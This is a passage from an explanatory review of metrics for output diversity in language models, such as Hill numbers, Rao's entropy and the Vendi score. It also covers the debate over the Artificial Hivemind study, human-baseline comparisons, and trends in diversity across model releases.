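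Another option is to estimate what the score would be with unlimited data. Chao and colleagues consider this safe at orders 1 and 2, but for richness they trust estimates only up to two or three times the original sample size. But in MeanRarity's bee data, the unlimited-data estimates seemed as unreliable as the raw scores for comparing communities. Collecting more answers is safer when practical. Otherwise, orders 1 and 2 are less affected by small samples than richness is.

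### Distances between answers

For a Hill number, any two different viewpoints are equally different. "Supermarkets are profiteering" is as far from "supermarkets have too much market power" as it is from "the central bank printed too much money". Rao's quadratic entropy adds the missing distances:

Q = Σ Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

In this formula, dᵢⱼ is the distance between viewpoints i and j, and the double sum runs over every pair. Q is the average distance between two answers drawn at random. If any two different explanations of inflation are a distance of 1 apart, Q is 0.475, the probability that two random answers disagree. If they are 0.5 apart, Q is 0.24.

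Researchers can also apply Rao's formula to the answers without sorting them into viewpoints. They turn each answer into an embedding and use 1 minus the cosine similarity as the distance. The result is the mean pairwise distance, except that Rao's formula also pairs each answer with itself, which lowers the score slightly. For 50 answers, the mean pairwise distance is 50/49 times Rao's score.

The average, Q, can rise when a viewpoint disappears. Suppose a model gives two opposed positions on price caps and a compromise, each in a third of its answers. The opposed positions are 1 apart and the compromise is 0.5 from each, so Q is 0.44. If the model drops the compromise and splits its answers evenly between the opposed positions, Q rises to 0.50.

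The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), is an effective number that takes similarity into account. The researcher makes a table of the similarities between all n answers, divides every entry by n and computes the table's eigenvalues, which add up to 1 and describe how much of the variation lies in each independent direction. The score is e raised to the entropy of the eigenvalues. If two answers have a similarity of 1 when they give the same explanation and 0 otherwise, the nonzero eigenvalues for the inflation chatbot are its four shares, and the Vendi score is 2.50, the same as the Hill number of order 1. If the similarity between different explanations is 0.5, the score drops to 2.04 with the same shares. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to the other Hill orders.

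Calculating a Vendi score doesn't require deciding what counts as a viewpoint, but any errors in the embeddings affect the score. In an example from Wright and colleagues, a claim about Claude Shannon and its denial had a similarity of 0.94. If a model gave half its users the claim and half the denial, the Vendi score would be 1.14, barely above the minimum of 1.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures of this kind. They built series of five datasets in which only variety, only balance or only disparity increased, and checked whether each measure put the five in the right order. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did fairly well on simulated points, but its average correlation with the correct order was about half as high on sentences from Wikipedia. On those sentences, the Vendi score averaged 0.77 and graph entropy,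 the best measure, averaged 0.88. No measure responded to one property alone, so a drop in any of these scores could mean that viewpoints disappeared, became less evenly represented or moved closer together.

The results also depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with one model but reasonable on both with another, and Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. However, they tested single sentences categorized by Wikipedia topic, such as prisons. A measure that can distinguish those topics may still fail to distinguish two paragraphs that disagree about prisons.

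### Distinct n-grams

An n-gram is a run of n words, and the distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number. It is cheap to compute and needs no embeddings, but it measures only wording. Take these two pairs of sentences:

- "Supermarkets raised prices to boost profits" and "Grocers charged more to fatten margins" make the same point. Of their 12 words, 11 are different, which gives a score of 0.92 for single words.
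- "Price caps cause shortages" and "Price caps prevent shortages" contradict each other. Of their 8 words, 5 are different, for a score of 0.63.

The pair with one viewpoint scores far higher than the pair with two. Long texts also score lower than short ones, because common words recur. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) correct for length in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* by dividing the number of distinct n-grams by the number that random draws would produce. They also report embedding distance and the Vendi score, and find that wording can stay varied while meaning narrows. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2025) likewise measures vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning separately.

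### Comparing two sources

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much two sets of shares differ. The sets can come from two models, or from one model in two different years. The formula subtracts the average entropy of the two sources from the entropy of their pooled answers:

JSD = H(pool) − ½[H(A) + H(B)]

Jensen-Shannon divergence, measured in bits, runs from 0 for sources with identical shares to 1 for sources with no viewpoint in common. If a second chatbot reverses the first one's shares, giving 5% to the money supply and 70% to government deficits, the divergence between them is 0.49 bits.

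Wright and colleagues use this measure to compare the claims of different models. It doesn't show whether either model's claims are diverse. Two chatbots that each repeat a single explanation have a divergence of 0 if the explanation is the same and 1 if it isn't. Small samples also exaggerate the difference. If a researcher drew two samples of ten claims from a model with 1,000 equally likely ones, the samples would hardly overlap, and the divergence would be close to 1 even though both came from the same model.

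### Within-source, between-source and pooled diversity

The same subtraction quantifies the difference between homogenisation and a filter bubble. Ecologists have long separated the diversity within each plot of land from the differences between plots. Schaeffer and colleagues apply this method to language models, treating each model as a plot. The method also works when each user is treated as a plot.

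At order 1, with equal numbers of answers from each source, the three kinds of diversity are related by a simple product:

pooled = within × between

Within-source diversity is e raised to the average entropy of the sources. Between-source diversity is an effective number of distinct sources. For two users it runs from 1, when they see the same mix, to 2, when they have nothing in common, and it equals e raised to their Jensen-Shannon divergence in nats. Suppose two users each get many answers to a question with two viewpoints:

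| What the two users see | Within each user | Between users | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see a 90/10 split | 1.38 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| One sees 90/10, the other 10/90 | 1.38 | 1.45 | 2.00 |
| Both see a 50/50 split | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The first row shows homogenisation and the second a filter bubble. Within-user diversity is equally low in both, but between-user diversity differs. Pooled diversity detects the homogenisation but misses the filter bubble, which scores the same 2.00 as the third row. Between-user diversity isn't enough alone either, because it is 1.00 in both the first and third rows.

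Measuring within-user diversity requires several answers per user. With only one answer each, every user has a within-user diversity of 1 and all the variety counts as a difference between users, so ordinary random variation would look like a filter bubble.

In Rao's quadratic entropy, the within and between parts are added, not multiplied, to give the pooled score. For the users with mirror-image splits, the within-user part is 0.18, the between-user part is 0.32 and the pooled score is 0.50. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the addition is exact when each source contributes the same number of answers and the between part uses each source's unscaled average embedding. Their charts rescale those averages, so the plotted values of 0.19 within models and 0.18 between them don't add up to the pooled 0.34.

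The split also affects whether a developer should combine several models. Combining them would help users if each model is repetitive but the models differ from one another, but it adds little if each model is varied and they all produce the same range of outputs.

### Lineage diversity

The measures so far suit answers to a fixed question. Chat logs are harder to measure because they cover millions of topics, and entropy would count "rent control" and "rent caps" as unrelated concepts. Qiu and colleagues therefore proposed lineage diversity, which they used to look for changes in users' messages after chatbot updates. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and used embeddings to arrange them in a tree. Specific concepts are at the tips, and they join into broader and broader groups up to a single root that contains them all.

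To calculate the score, one draws two concepts at random from the messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both. Dividing the size of the whole tree by the size of that branch gives a ratio. Two unrelated concepts meet only at the root, so their ratio is 1. For two identical concepts the "branch" is a single tip, and the ratio equals the number of concepts in the tree. If |T| is the size of the tree and R is the average ratio over all pairs, then

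D = (log |T| − log R) / log |T|

The logarithms put the score on a scale from 0, when all concepts are identical, to 1, when all are unrelated. In a tree of 10,000 concepts with an average ratio of 100, the base-10 logarithms are 4 and 2, so lineage diversity is (4 − 2)/4, or 0.5. This happens, for example, when every pair of concepts falls within a branch that holds a hundredth of the tree.

The score is also 0.5 in a very different case, where 99% of the pairs are unrelated and 1% are identical. The identical pairs have a ratio of 10,000, which brings the average to about 101. Because the formula averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, a small amount of exact repetition can outweigh everything else. A drop in lineage diversity could therefore mean that people's concerns have moved closer together, or only that one concept has become a little more popular.

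For the same reason, the formula works badly on a handful of viewpoints. If the four explanations of inflation are separate tips in the tree of 10,000 concepts, the score is 0.07 whether they are unrelated or all meet in a branch of 100 concepts, because 52.5% of random pairs are identical. The tree also groups concepts by subject, so someone who argues for rent control and someone who argues against it may both count as mentioning rent control. Qiu and colleagues check their results with several other measures, including the entropy of broad topics.

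### Matching the metric to the question

| Metric | Question it can answer over time | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Richness (order 0) | Have viewpoints appeared or vanished? | Sample coverage and the rules for telling viewpoints apart |
| Shannon entropy | Is the next answer becoming easier to predict? | As for richness |
| Hill number, order 1 | How many equally common viewpoints is the mix worth? | As for richness |
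| Hill number, order 2 | Are the commonest viewpoints taking over? | As for richness, though coverage matters less |
| Mean pairwise distance (Rao's Q) | Are random pairs of answers becoming more alike in content? | Embedding model and typical answer length |
| Vendi score | Roughly how many dissimilar answers does the sample contain? | Embedding model and number of answers |
| Distinct n-grams | Is the wording becoming more repetitive? | Language and amount of text |
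| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Are two sources converging, or how far has one source moved? | Coverage of both samples |
| Within-source diversity | Does each user or model have a narrower mix than before? | Number of answers per source |
| Between-source diversity | Are users or models becoming more alike? | Number of answers per source |
| Pooled diversity | Is the total range across all sources shrinking? | The set of sources and their weights |
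| Lineage diversity | Are the concepts in a large body of text crowding into fewer branches? | The concept tree |

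## Choosing a baseline: the dispute over the Artificial Hivemind

None of these metrics has a normal range. If a chatbot's answers have an average cosine similarity of 0.8, the chatbot may be repeating itself, or 0.8 may be typical of any group of writers answering the same question. A researcher can only find out by comparing the score with a baseline, and different baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. Since September 2026, the choice of baseline has been at the centre of a dispute over a prominent study of sameness among language models.

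### The Hivemind study

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gathered 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. One asked for a 30-word essay on global warming, according to The Hechinger Report. The researchers put 100 of the requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers per model and turned each answer into an embedding. The study won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

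In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. As a further check, the researchers pooled all 1,250 answers that 25 of the models gave to a request and picked out the 50 most alike. Those 50 came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own way of answering.

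The researchers also collected 31,250 human ratings: 18,750 scores for single answers and 12,500 choices between two answers, with 25 people judging each item. The raters often disagreed about which answer was better. AI judges and reward models, which stand in for human raters during post-training, matched the average human rating less well when an answer divided people or when people liked several answers about equally. The ratings suggest that these requests have many acceptable answers. But they can't show that models are less diverse than people, because the raters judged only model-written answers and wrote none themselves.

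### Different ideas can still score 0.7

Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with only one baseline, pairs of answers to different requests. Those pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2, so a score of 0.8 looked extremely high. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this baseline is far too easy to beat, because it compares, for instance, a blurb for an invented religion with an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two people's blurbs for the religion would also score far above 0.2, however much they differed.

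Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to know how similar two answers to the same request are when they express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". They used answers from 43 models, shared by Jiang's team, and sorted them by idea in two ways. For 50 requests, software grouped the answers by their embeddings. For 15 requests, the language model Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each request and assigned every answer one core idea, without using embeddings.

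| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | Almost none | About 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by Claude) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by embedding) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs (Jiang and colleagues) | Not given | 81% | 61% |

The bottom row comes from a test with a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the ordinary settings gave figures at least as high. Pairs from the original study pass 0.8 either 1.9 or 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas, depending on the sorting method. The stricter comparison therefore still shows some convergence. At the lower threshold of 0.7, the ratio is only 1.3 to 1.5, so passing 0.7 is only weak evidence that two answers share an idea.

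Moving the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. The typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.26 on one request to 0.90 on another, so a cut-off that is strict for the first is meaningless for the second. Similarity is also a mediocre guide to whether two answers share an idea. A pair of answers with the same idea has a higher similarity than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time.

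The stricter baseline also has a weakness, because it comes from model answers. If all models share a style, that style makes their different ideas look alike, and the test understates how narrow their answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to unrelated requests were barely more similar when one model wrote both (0.111) than when two models did (0.109). Style alone therefore adds almost nothing to similarity across topics, but it may add something within a topic. Human answers would settle the matter. The researchers tried to collect some for three requests, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of what the crowdworkers submitted.

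The finding that the 50 most similar answers came from eight models also lacks a human baseline. If the models were completely interchangeable, 50 answers picked at random from the 1,250 would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows how many writers the 50 most similar answers would come from if 25 independent humans had written them.

### One river and many rare metaphors

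The best-known figure in the Hivemind paper plots answers to the request "Write a metaphor involving time". In the original version, Jiang and colleagues wrote that the answers from 25 models "form just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, but the picture shows only two, which account for less than a fifth of the variation in the answers that Jiang's team shared. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore had Claude Fable 5 read the answers and record what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 original answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new answers from 15 mostly newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of these, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offer several metaphors.

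So the second cluster was an artefact, but the correction hardly makes the models look more varied. The river metaphor dominates even more than the original description suggested, and answers that give a single metaphor nearly always use it. Most of the rare metaphors in the newer answers come from five models that tend to reply with a list, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appear only in such lists.

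Time is an extreme example, however. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 11 other topics before collecting any data, and time was the least diverse of the twelve by their within-model measures. When Claude sorted the answers by idea, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time but only 23% of those about nature. People have also compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus. A group of people might well mostly compare time to a river too, in which case the models would be faithfully reproducing a human habit.

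### Rewording the request

Jiang and colleagues originally concluded that the problem needed solutions "at the model training level" after trying min-p, a way of choosing tokens that is supposed to increase diversity, and finding that the answers stayed similar. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p's own human evaluations show no gain in diversity, so its failure is no evidence against other methods that leave the model unchanged.

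They tested the easiest such method, rewording the request. They asked for creativity or originality in five different ways, and the most effective was telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. This raised the effective rank of the pooled answers, a measure of how many independent directions their embeddings spread in, from 44 to 120. The answers also became shorter, so extra length can't explain the rise.

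The number of ideas did not clearly change. Claude counted the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas per topic before and 4.0 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among answers it could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to 34%. But the count included only ideas that appeared in at least 10 of 100 answers, and the share of answers that fitted none of these roughly doubled. Those answers might contain many new ideas that each appeared a few times, or just odd phrasing, and this method can't distinguish between the two. Nobody checked whether the new metaphors were good.

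The experiment shows that a company could raise its embedding scores just by adding a sentence to every request. It is still unclear whether users would see more ideas as a result. Kirsten and colleagues tested ten models on two sets of questions with many valid answers and found that neither a higher temperature nor different ways of asking resolved the narrowness.

### What changed in the second version

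Jiang and colleagues posted a revised version on 6 October 2026, a week after the reanalysis. It makes concessions on all three disputed points:

- The "two primary clusters" have become "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", which describes the picture rather than the answers.
- The revised text calls the pairs of answers to different requests "not a matched baseline".
- Changes to training are now one part of the remedy rather than the place where the remedy has to come from.

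The revision keeps the figures of 79% and 71 to 82%, and the abstract still refers to "long-term AI safety risks". The revision is also uneven, since the appendix on limitations still presents the river and the weaver as a "dichotomy". According to that appendix, embedding similarity may miss some of the variation between creative answers, and the study doesn't establish why models converge.

Both teams now broadly agree about the measurements but disagree about how alarming they are. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the within-model test on their newer models, the average similarity was 0.805, in line with the original result. Neither team has the human answers that would help decide how alarming that figure is.

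### A human baseline from newspaper debates

Kim and colleagues do have human answers, which come from Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that ended in 2018. Several invited writers answered each question in short essays. The researchers used 195 of these debates, with 1,039 essays, and left out questions whose answers change quickly with the news. They then put the same questions to five models from different companies. For each question, they collected as many answers from each model as there had been human writers, then chose one representative main argument per model.

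They scored the arguments by how many were unique within a debate. A simple count would be unfair to large groups, because the more writers there are, the likelier it is that somebody else makes the same point. The formula therefore asks what would happen in samples of equal size:

U = (1/n) Σ C(n − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, m is the sample size, and dᵢ is the number of other arguments that substantially overlap with argument i. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that argument i has no match among the m − 1 others drawn with it, and the formula averages this over all arguments. The researchers set m to five, or to the number of human writers if there were fewer than five.

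If two of the nine writers in a debate make the same argument and the other seven each make their own, the seven score 1. Each writer in the matching pair scores C(7, 4)/C(8, 4), or 35/70, because the other is missing from half of the possible samples. The unique rate is (7 + 0.5 + 0.5)/9, or 0.89. If five models all make the same argument, each has four matches, and the rate is 0.

Across the 195 debates, 65.3% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models answered that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote about religious purification, or about hygiene rules that differ between cultures and cause misunderstandings.

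The gap also appears in longer essays from the magazine Boston Review, where 78.6% of human arguments and 18.4% of the models' were unique. Models might have memorised old debates, so the researchers looked separately at six forums published from May 2025 onwards, after the training cutoffs of three of the five models. The gap there was smaller but still large, with rates of 84.0% for humans and 35.6% for the models.

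### What the comparison leaves out

Editors of a debate page have good reason to invite people who disagree and to avoid repeating an argument, whereas the models got only the question, with no hint that anybody wanted an unusual answer. Reducing each model to one representative argument also removes any variety among its repeated answers. The 3.4% figure therefore describes how often the typical answers of five models differ, while the 65.3% figure describes a panel probably chosen for its differences. Members of the public asked the same questions might repeat one another much more. Poole-Dayan and colleagues instead took their human viewpoints from a broad sample of Americans, which comes closer to the public but gives less developed arguments.

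In one of two attempts to make the comparison fairer, Kim and colleagues asked each model for a whole set of essays at once and told it to vary the arguments as widely as possible, which is closer to an editor's job. The unique rate rose to 45% for the GPT model, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini, which exceeded the human panel's rate. But unique arguments aren't necessarily the ones people make, and a typical model's set covered only 50 to 55% of the distinct human arguments. All five models together covered 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments made by several people and 67.8% of those made by only one.

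This partial recovery needs a baseline too, since another panel of human writers would also miss some of the first panel's arguments. The unique rate gives a rough idea of how many. 65.3% of human arguments had no match among up to four fellow writers, so only about 35% had one, which is less than the half the model recovered. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one counts arguments and the other counts clusters of overlapping arguments, and editors who avoid duplicates lower the human figure. Still, they don't suggest that a model asked for variety covers human opinion worse than a few more invited writers would. The more serious difference is in the default answers, which people get if they don't know to ask for variety.

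The other test used 16 debates in which humans and models shared a main argument. The researchers gave the models one writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, then examined the supporting reasons. Among the human writers, 41.0% of supporting reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% in the models' default essays. When a model wrote as each person in turn, the rate rose to only 18.4%. This weakens the objection that the models merely lacked a point of view to write from, although 16 debates is a small sample.

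The models also tended to give more general reasons than human writers did. A human writer might cite the flood damage from Hurricane Sandy where a model mentions "research" or a need for investment. General reasons are harder to check, because they don't name a case that a reader could look up and find to be wrong.

### Asking 105 models for one word

The debate study used an AI judge for matching, and the Hivemind study used embeddings. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids both by asking for answers so short that a program can compare them exactly. Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each.

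"Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "Sahara" 99% for deserts. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single word made up at least 80% of answers, and in the median category the top word made up 58%. When asked only to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. If each reply is a random draw from the pool, someone who asks three of these models for a tree will get "oak" from all three about 86% of the time.

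Parikh checked several innocent explanations:

- The one-word limit isn't responsible for the strongest favourites. Without it, 95% of the models' replies still led with oak.
- Small or eccentric models don't drive the result. The 87 models from major labs were slightly more concentrated than the whole group.
- The models aren't just choosing common words. "Potato" is more frequent in English than "carrot", but it accounted for 4 of 828 vegetables. If the models had drawn words in proportion to their frequency, the favourite would have averaged 12% of answers rather than 63%.

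When models don't give the most common answer, they mostly give the same second choice. Of the condiments that weren't ketchup, 91% were mustard. Asking for something unusual helps only a little. In an earlier round with 44 models, a request for an unusual fruit produced 12 different fruits instead of 4, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. The reworded metaphors showed a similar pattern, with more variety but no clear gain in the number of common ideas.

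Parikh scores individual models by surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of an answer's share among all the other models' answers. An answer that makes up half of the others' answers scores 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter scores 2 bits. Model averages ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model. However, some of the models that looked most original were mainly more random. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 at the usual temperature of 1 but only 0.94, the lowest of all, at a temperature of zero.

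The census also has a human baseline. Psychologists have long asked people to list members of a category, and Parikh compared the first item on people's lists with the models' answers in 20 shared categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31% of people listed oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14% of people but appeared in 3 of 828 model answers.

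The people were American undergraduates in about 2004, who wrote lists rather than single answers, so the comparison isn't exact. One of the two exceptions shows how much the choice of people matters. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, while the models' answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others. A more international group would presumably have given far more diverse answers to that question.

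The answer "oak" misinforms nobody and is not a viewpoint, but the census shows that models from more than twenty labs can agree strongly when nothing about the question favours one answer. This gives users reason to be more careful about treating agreement between chatbots as confirmation. When people reach the same conclusion independently, their agreement is some evidence for it, but models may agree because they share a tendency to give that answer.

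### When models ought to agree

A human baseline shows how models differ from people, but not which of them should change. If a tenth of the public thought the sun went round the earth, a model that matched the public would give that answer to a tenth of its users. When the evidence settles a question and answers still differ, some users get a wrong one. Accurate models have to agree on such questions, just as competent doctors should agree that antibiotics don't cure a cold.

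Agreement can also be defended on some questions of judgement. Kim and colleagues point out that a distinctive argument isn't necessarily a better one. The models' advice on cleanliness may be the most sensible answer in the debate, and someone who only wants to know how often to wash might reasonably prefer it to an essay on religious purification. Dhingra, in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, argues that variation is good or bad only relative to the aim of a task, and separates four kinds of aim: factual accuracy, usefulness to the user, representation of society, and safety. Refusing a dangerous request every time serves safety, for example, but always describing the same kind of family may represent society badly.

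Kirsten and colleagues accept that diversity shouldn't always be as high as possible, and they see consistency as complementing diversity rather than opposing it. They worry about correct answers that still narrow what people can learn, as in their example of the prime-number proofs. Before measuring anything, they would ask what makes an answer valid and why the question has more than one valid answer.

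Those questions often have different answers for different parts of one reply. Last year's inflation rate is a matter of record, so models should all give the same figure, but their explanations of what caused the inflation need not match.

It is hard to decide which questions count as settled. A chatbot trained on the astronomy of 1500 would have told everyone that the sun goes round the earth, and a panel of the best astronomers of the day would have marked the answer correct. An expert panel is still a better judge of validity than a popular vote on most factual questions, but it can share the blind spots of the models it is judging. One safeguard is to require models to agree on the answer the evidence strongly favours, but allow them to describe the best argument against it, so that a reader who later meets new evidence knows what it might overturn.

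## Tracking diversity across model releases

Comparing models with newspaper writers or undergraduates at one moment can't show whether newer models are narrower than older ones. Two large studies have looked for a trend across several years of releases, with opposite results. Wright and colleagues found that newer models in most families make a wider range of claims than their predecessors. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found that models from rival companies give increasingly similar answers to creative requests.

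### More claims from newer models

Wright and colleagues drew their 27 models from four families: OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. They date the oldest to November 2022, and the newest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. The 155 topics included free speech, nuclear weapons, and people and events associated with 12 countries. A model's score is its effective number of claims per topic, calculated at order 1 and equal coverage.

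Diversity scores rose across releases in the GPT, Llama and Gemma families, at most model sizes, but not in Qwen. The largest jumps came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, more than five times as many as GPT-4o. However, these trends are based on few releases, with three models from OpenAI and three or four versions in each of the other families.

A higher score also doesn't mean that different users get different answers, because the method pools all of a model's claims. The rise could therefore come partly from longer or more detailed answers, which would help each reader without making the answers differ more from one another.

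The trend also depends on the measure. When the researchers scored the same answers by average embedding similarity, they saw little change over time except in Gemma 1 and GPT-5, and the effects of model size and retrieval disappeared. They argue that embeddings are too coarse to distinguish claims, which is plausible given how poorly embeddings separate a claim from its denial. The improvement in GPT-5 is better supported than the rest of the trend because it appears on both measures.

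### Model size, retrieval and web search

Smaller models made more diverse claims than larger ones. Compared with medium-sized models, those with up to 8 billion parameters scored about 219 higher, and those with 27 billion or more scored about 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same material on a given topic. Smaller models may also score higher because they make more false claims, which count towards the score. Size doesn't fully determine the score, since GPT-5 had the highest and is probably larger than any of the open models, although OpenAI has not disclosed its size.

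Retrieval increased the diversity of claims much more than changing model size did. When the researchers gave each model passages from the top 20 Google results for the topic, the effective number of claims rose by about 656. Even so, every model stayed below a baseline built directly from up to 40 web pages per topic.

| Source of the claims | Effective number per topic |
|---|---|
| Average model without retrieval | 940 |
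| Average model with retrieval | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the highest-scoring model | 2,621 |
| Up to 40 Google results | 3,110 |

Retrieval may help less in a commercial chatbot. Wright and colleagues shuffled the relevant passages so that different requests drew on different ones. A chatbot that reads the same three top-ranked pages for every user would draw on less varied material. Wright and colleagues also warn that the benefit could vanish if model-written text comes to dominate the pages that models retrieve.

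News reports have misstated the gap in diversity between GPT-5 and search. Wright and colleagues correctly write that search is at least 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reversed the comparison but kept the percentage, reporting that GPT-5 gives "at least 18.7 per cent less varied information than Google". The correct figure there is 15.7%, because the difference of 489 claims is 18.7% of GPT-5's score but 15.7% of the score for search.

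Both percentages are minimums, because the sample of web pages had much lower coverage than the models' answers and so missed more of the available claims. However, the baseline represents what a population could learn from search if its members read widely and clicked on different links, and hardly anyone opens 40 search results. If most people read only the first two or three pages, they get a narrower range of claims from search than the baseline does.

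### Countries and languages

Without retrieval, the models' claims were about equally diverse for most countries, with somewhat higher scores for Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. Retrieval increased diversity more for general topics and for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for topics from the other countries. Across the 12 countries and the general topics, the gain from retrieval correlated at 0.73 with the diversity of the search results. The researchers searched from the US region, so the search results may have under-represented what people in other countries write about their own history.

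They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. English-language Wikipedia matched a significantly wider range of the models' claims for five of the eight countries tested, and the local-language version did so for none. Someone asking about these topics in English is therefore more likely to get the account English speakers wrote. Part of the gap may come from article length, since a longer English article contains more claims to match. The models also answered only in English, so the comparison doesn't show what a Korean speaker would get by asking in Korean.

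### Rival models draw closer together

Patel and colleagues compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered every prompt in two sets once. The first set was the Alternate Uses Task, a standard psychological test of creativity, which asks for original uses for ten everyday objects, such as a shoe or a hammer. The second was the 100 open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues used in the Hivemind study. The researchers measured the embedding distance between two models' answers to the same prompt.

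The researchers listed the 27 months in which at least one of their models came out and grouped them, in order, into nine bins of three. Equal calendar periods would have left some bins almost empty, because releases were rare in 2023 and very frequent by 2026. Within each bin, the researchers compared only models from different providers. They then fitted a straight line to the distances, using the bin number as the measure of time.

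A provider with six models in a bin would appear in many more pairs than a provider with one. To prevent this, the researchers picked one model at random from each provider in each bin, fitted the line, and repeated this 1,000 times. All 1,000 lines sloped downwards for both sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Average distance, earliest bin | Average distance, latest bin | Median change per bin |
|---|---|---|---|
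| Alternate Uses Task | About 0.50 | Below 0.40 | −0.0139 |
| 100 open-ended requests | About 0.34 | Just above 0.32 | −0.0017 |

Diversity fell substantially on the Alternate Uses Task, even though the instructions ask for uses that are as original and unexpected as possible. It fell only slightly on ordinary requests, mostly from 2025 onwards. The bins cover different lengths of time, so neither slope converts into a rate per year.

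All 1,000 lines agree, so the result doesn't depend on which model represents each provider. But this agreement is less conclusive than it sounds, because every line used the same prompts, the same single answers and the same embedding model. The resampling also doesn't keep the set of providers constant. If newer companies' models resemble the existing ones, the average distance would fall even if the original companies' models stayed as far apart as before. The earliest bins had the fewest models but the most influence on the line.

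Answer length could also affect measured diversity. Patel and colleagues did not control for it, and they turned each model's whole list of uses for an object into one embedding. Two lists of 20 uses for a hammer will probably share more uses than two lists of five, which would tend to make their embeddings more similar. Longer answers could lower the distance between models while raising the number of claims that Wright and colleagues count. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compared models from 2024 and 2026 and found the newer ones wordier. The older models had a higher ratio of distinct words to total words, but the newer ones used more distinct words overall, so either group could look more varied depending on the measure.

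### How both results can be true

The two studies measure different things. Wright and colleagues measured variety within one model's answers to differently worded requests for information, in claims. Patel and colleagues measured the difference between models' answers to the same, mostly creative, prompts, in embedding distance. Suppose there are two models that explain inflation, and each gives its explanations equally often:

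| | Model A | Model B | Within each | Between | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old versions | Money supply, deficits | Energy prices, supply chains | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| New versions, first scenario | Those four, wages and company pricing | The same six | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| New versions, second scenario | Money supply, deficits, energy prices | The same three | 3 | 1 | 3 |

In both scenarios, each model becomes more varied and the two models become more alike, which fits both studies. But the total number of explanations rises to six in the first scenario and falls to three in the second. People who use only one chatbot are better off either way, while people who compare both lose an explanation in the second scenario.

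Neither study reports how pooled diversity changed over time, so they don't show whether the public as a whole now has access to a wider or narrower range of claims. Wright and colleagues have published their data, and a useful next step would be to calculate pooled diversity for each year's models. However, the newest models in that data were released just as the convergence on open-ended requests was becoming visible.

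Parikh's census of one-word answers avoids the problem of length. It includes GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, the same three generations that Wright and colleagues tested. The models' average surprisal, which is higher when a model's answers are rarer among other models' answers, fell from 2.06 bits to 1.63 and then 1.47. The last step is within the margin of error, but the overall fall isn't. OpenAI's models therefore gave more typical one-word answers over the same releases in which their longer answers came to contain many more distinct claims.

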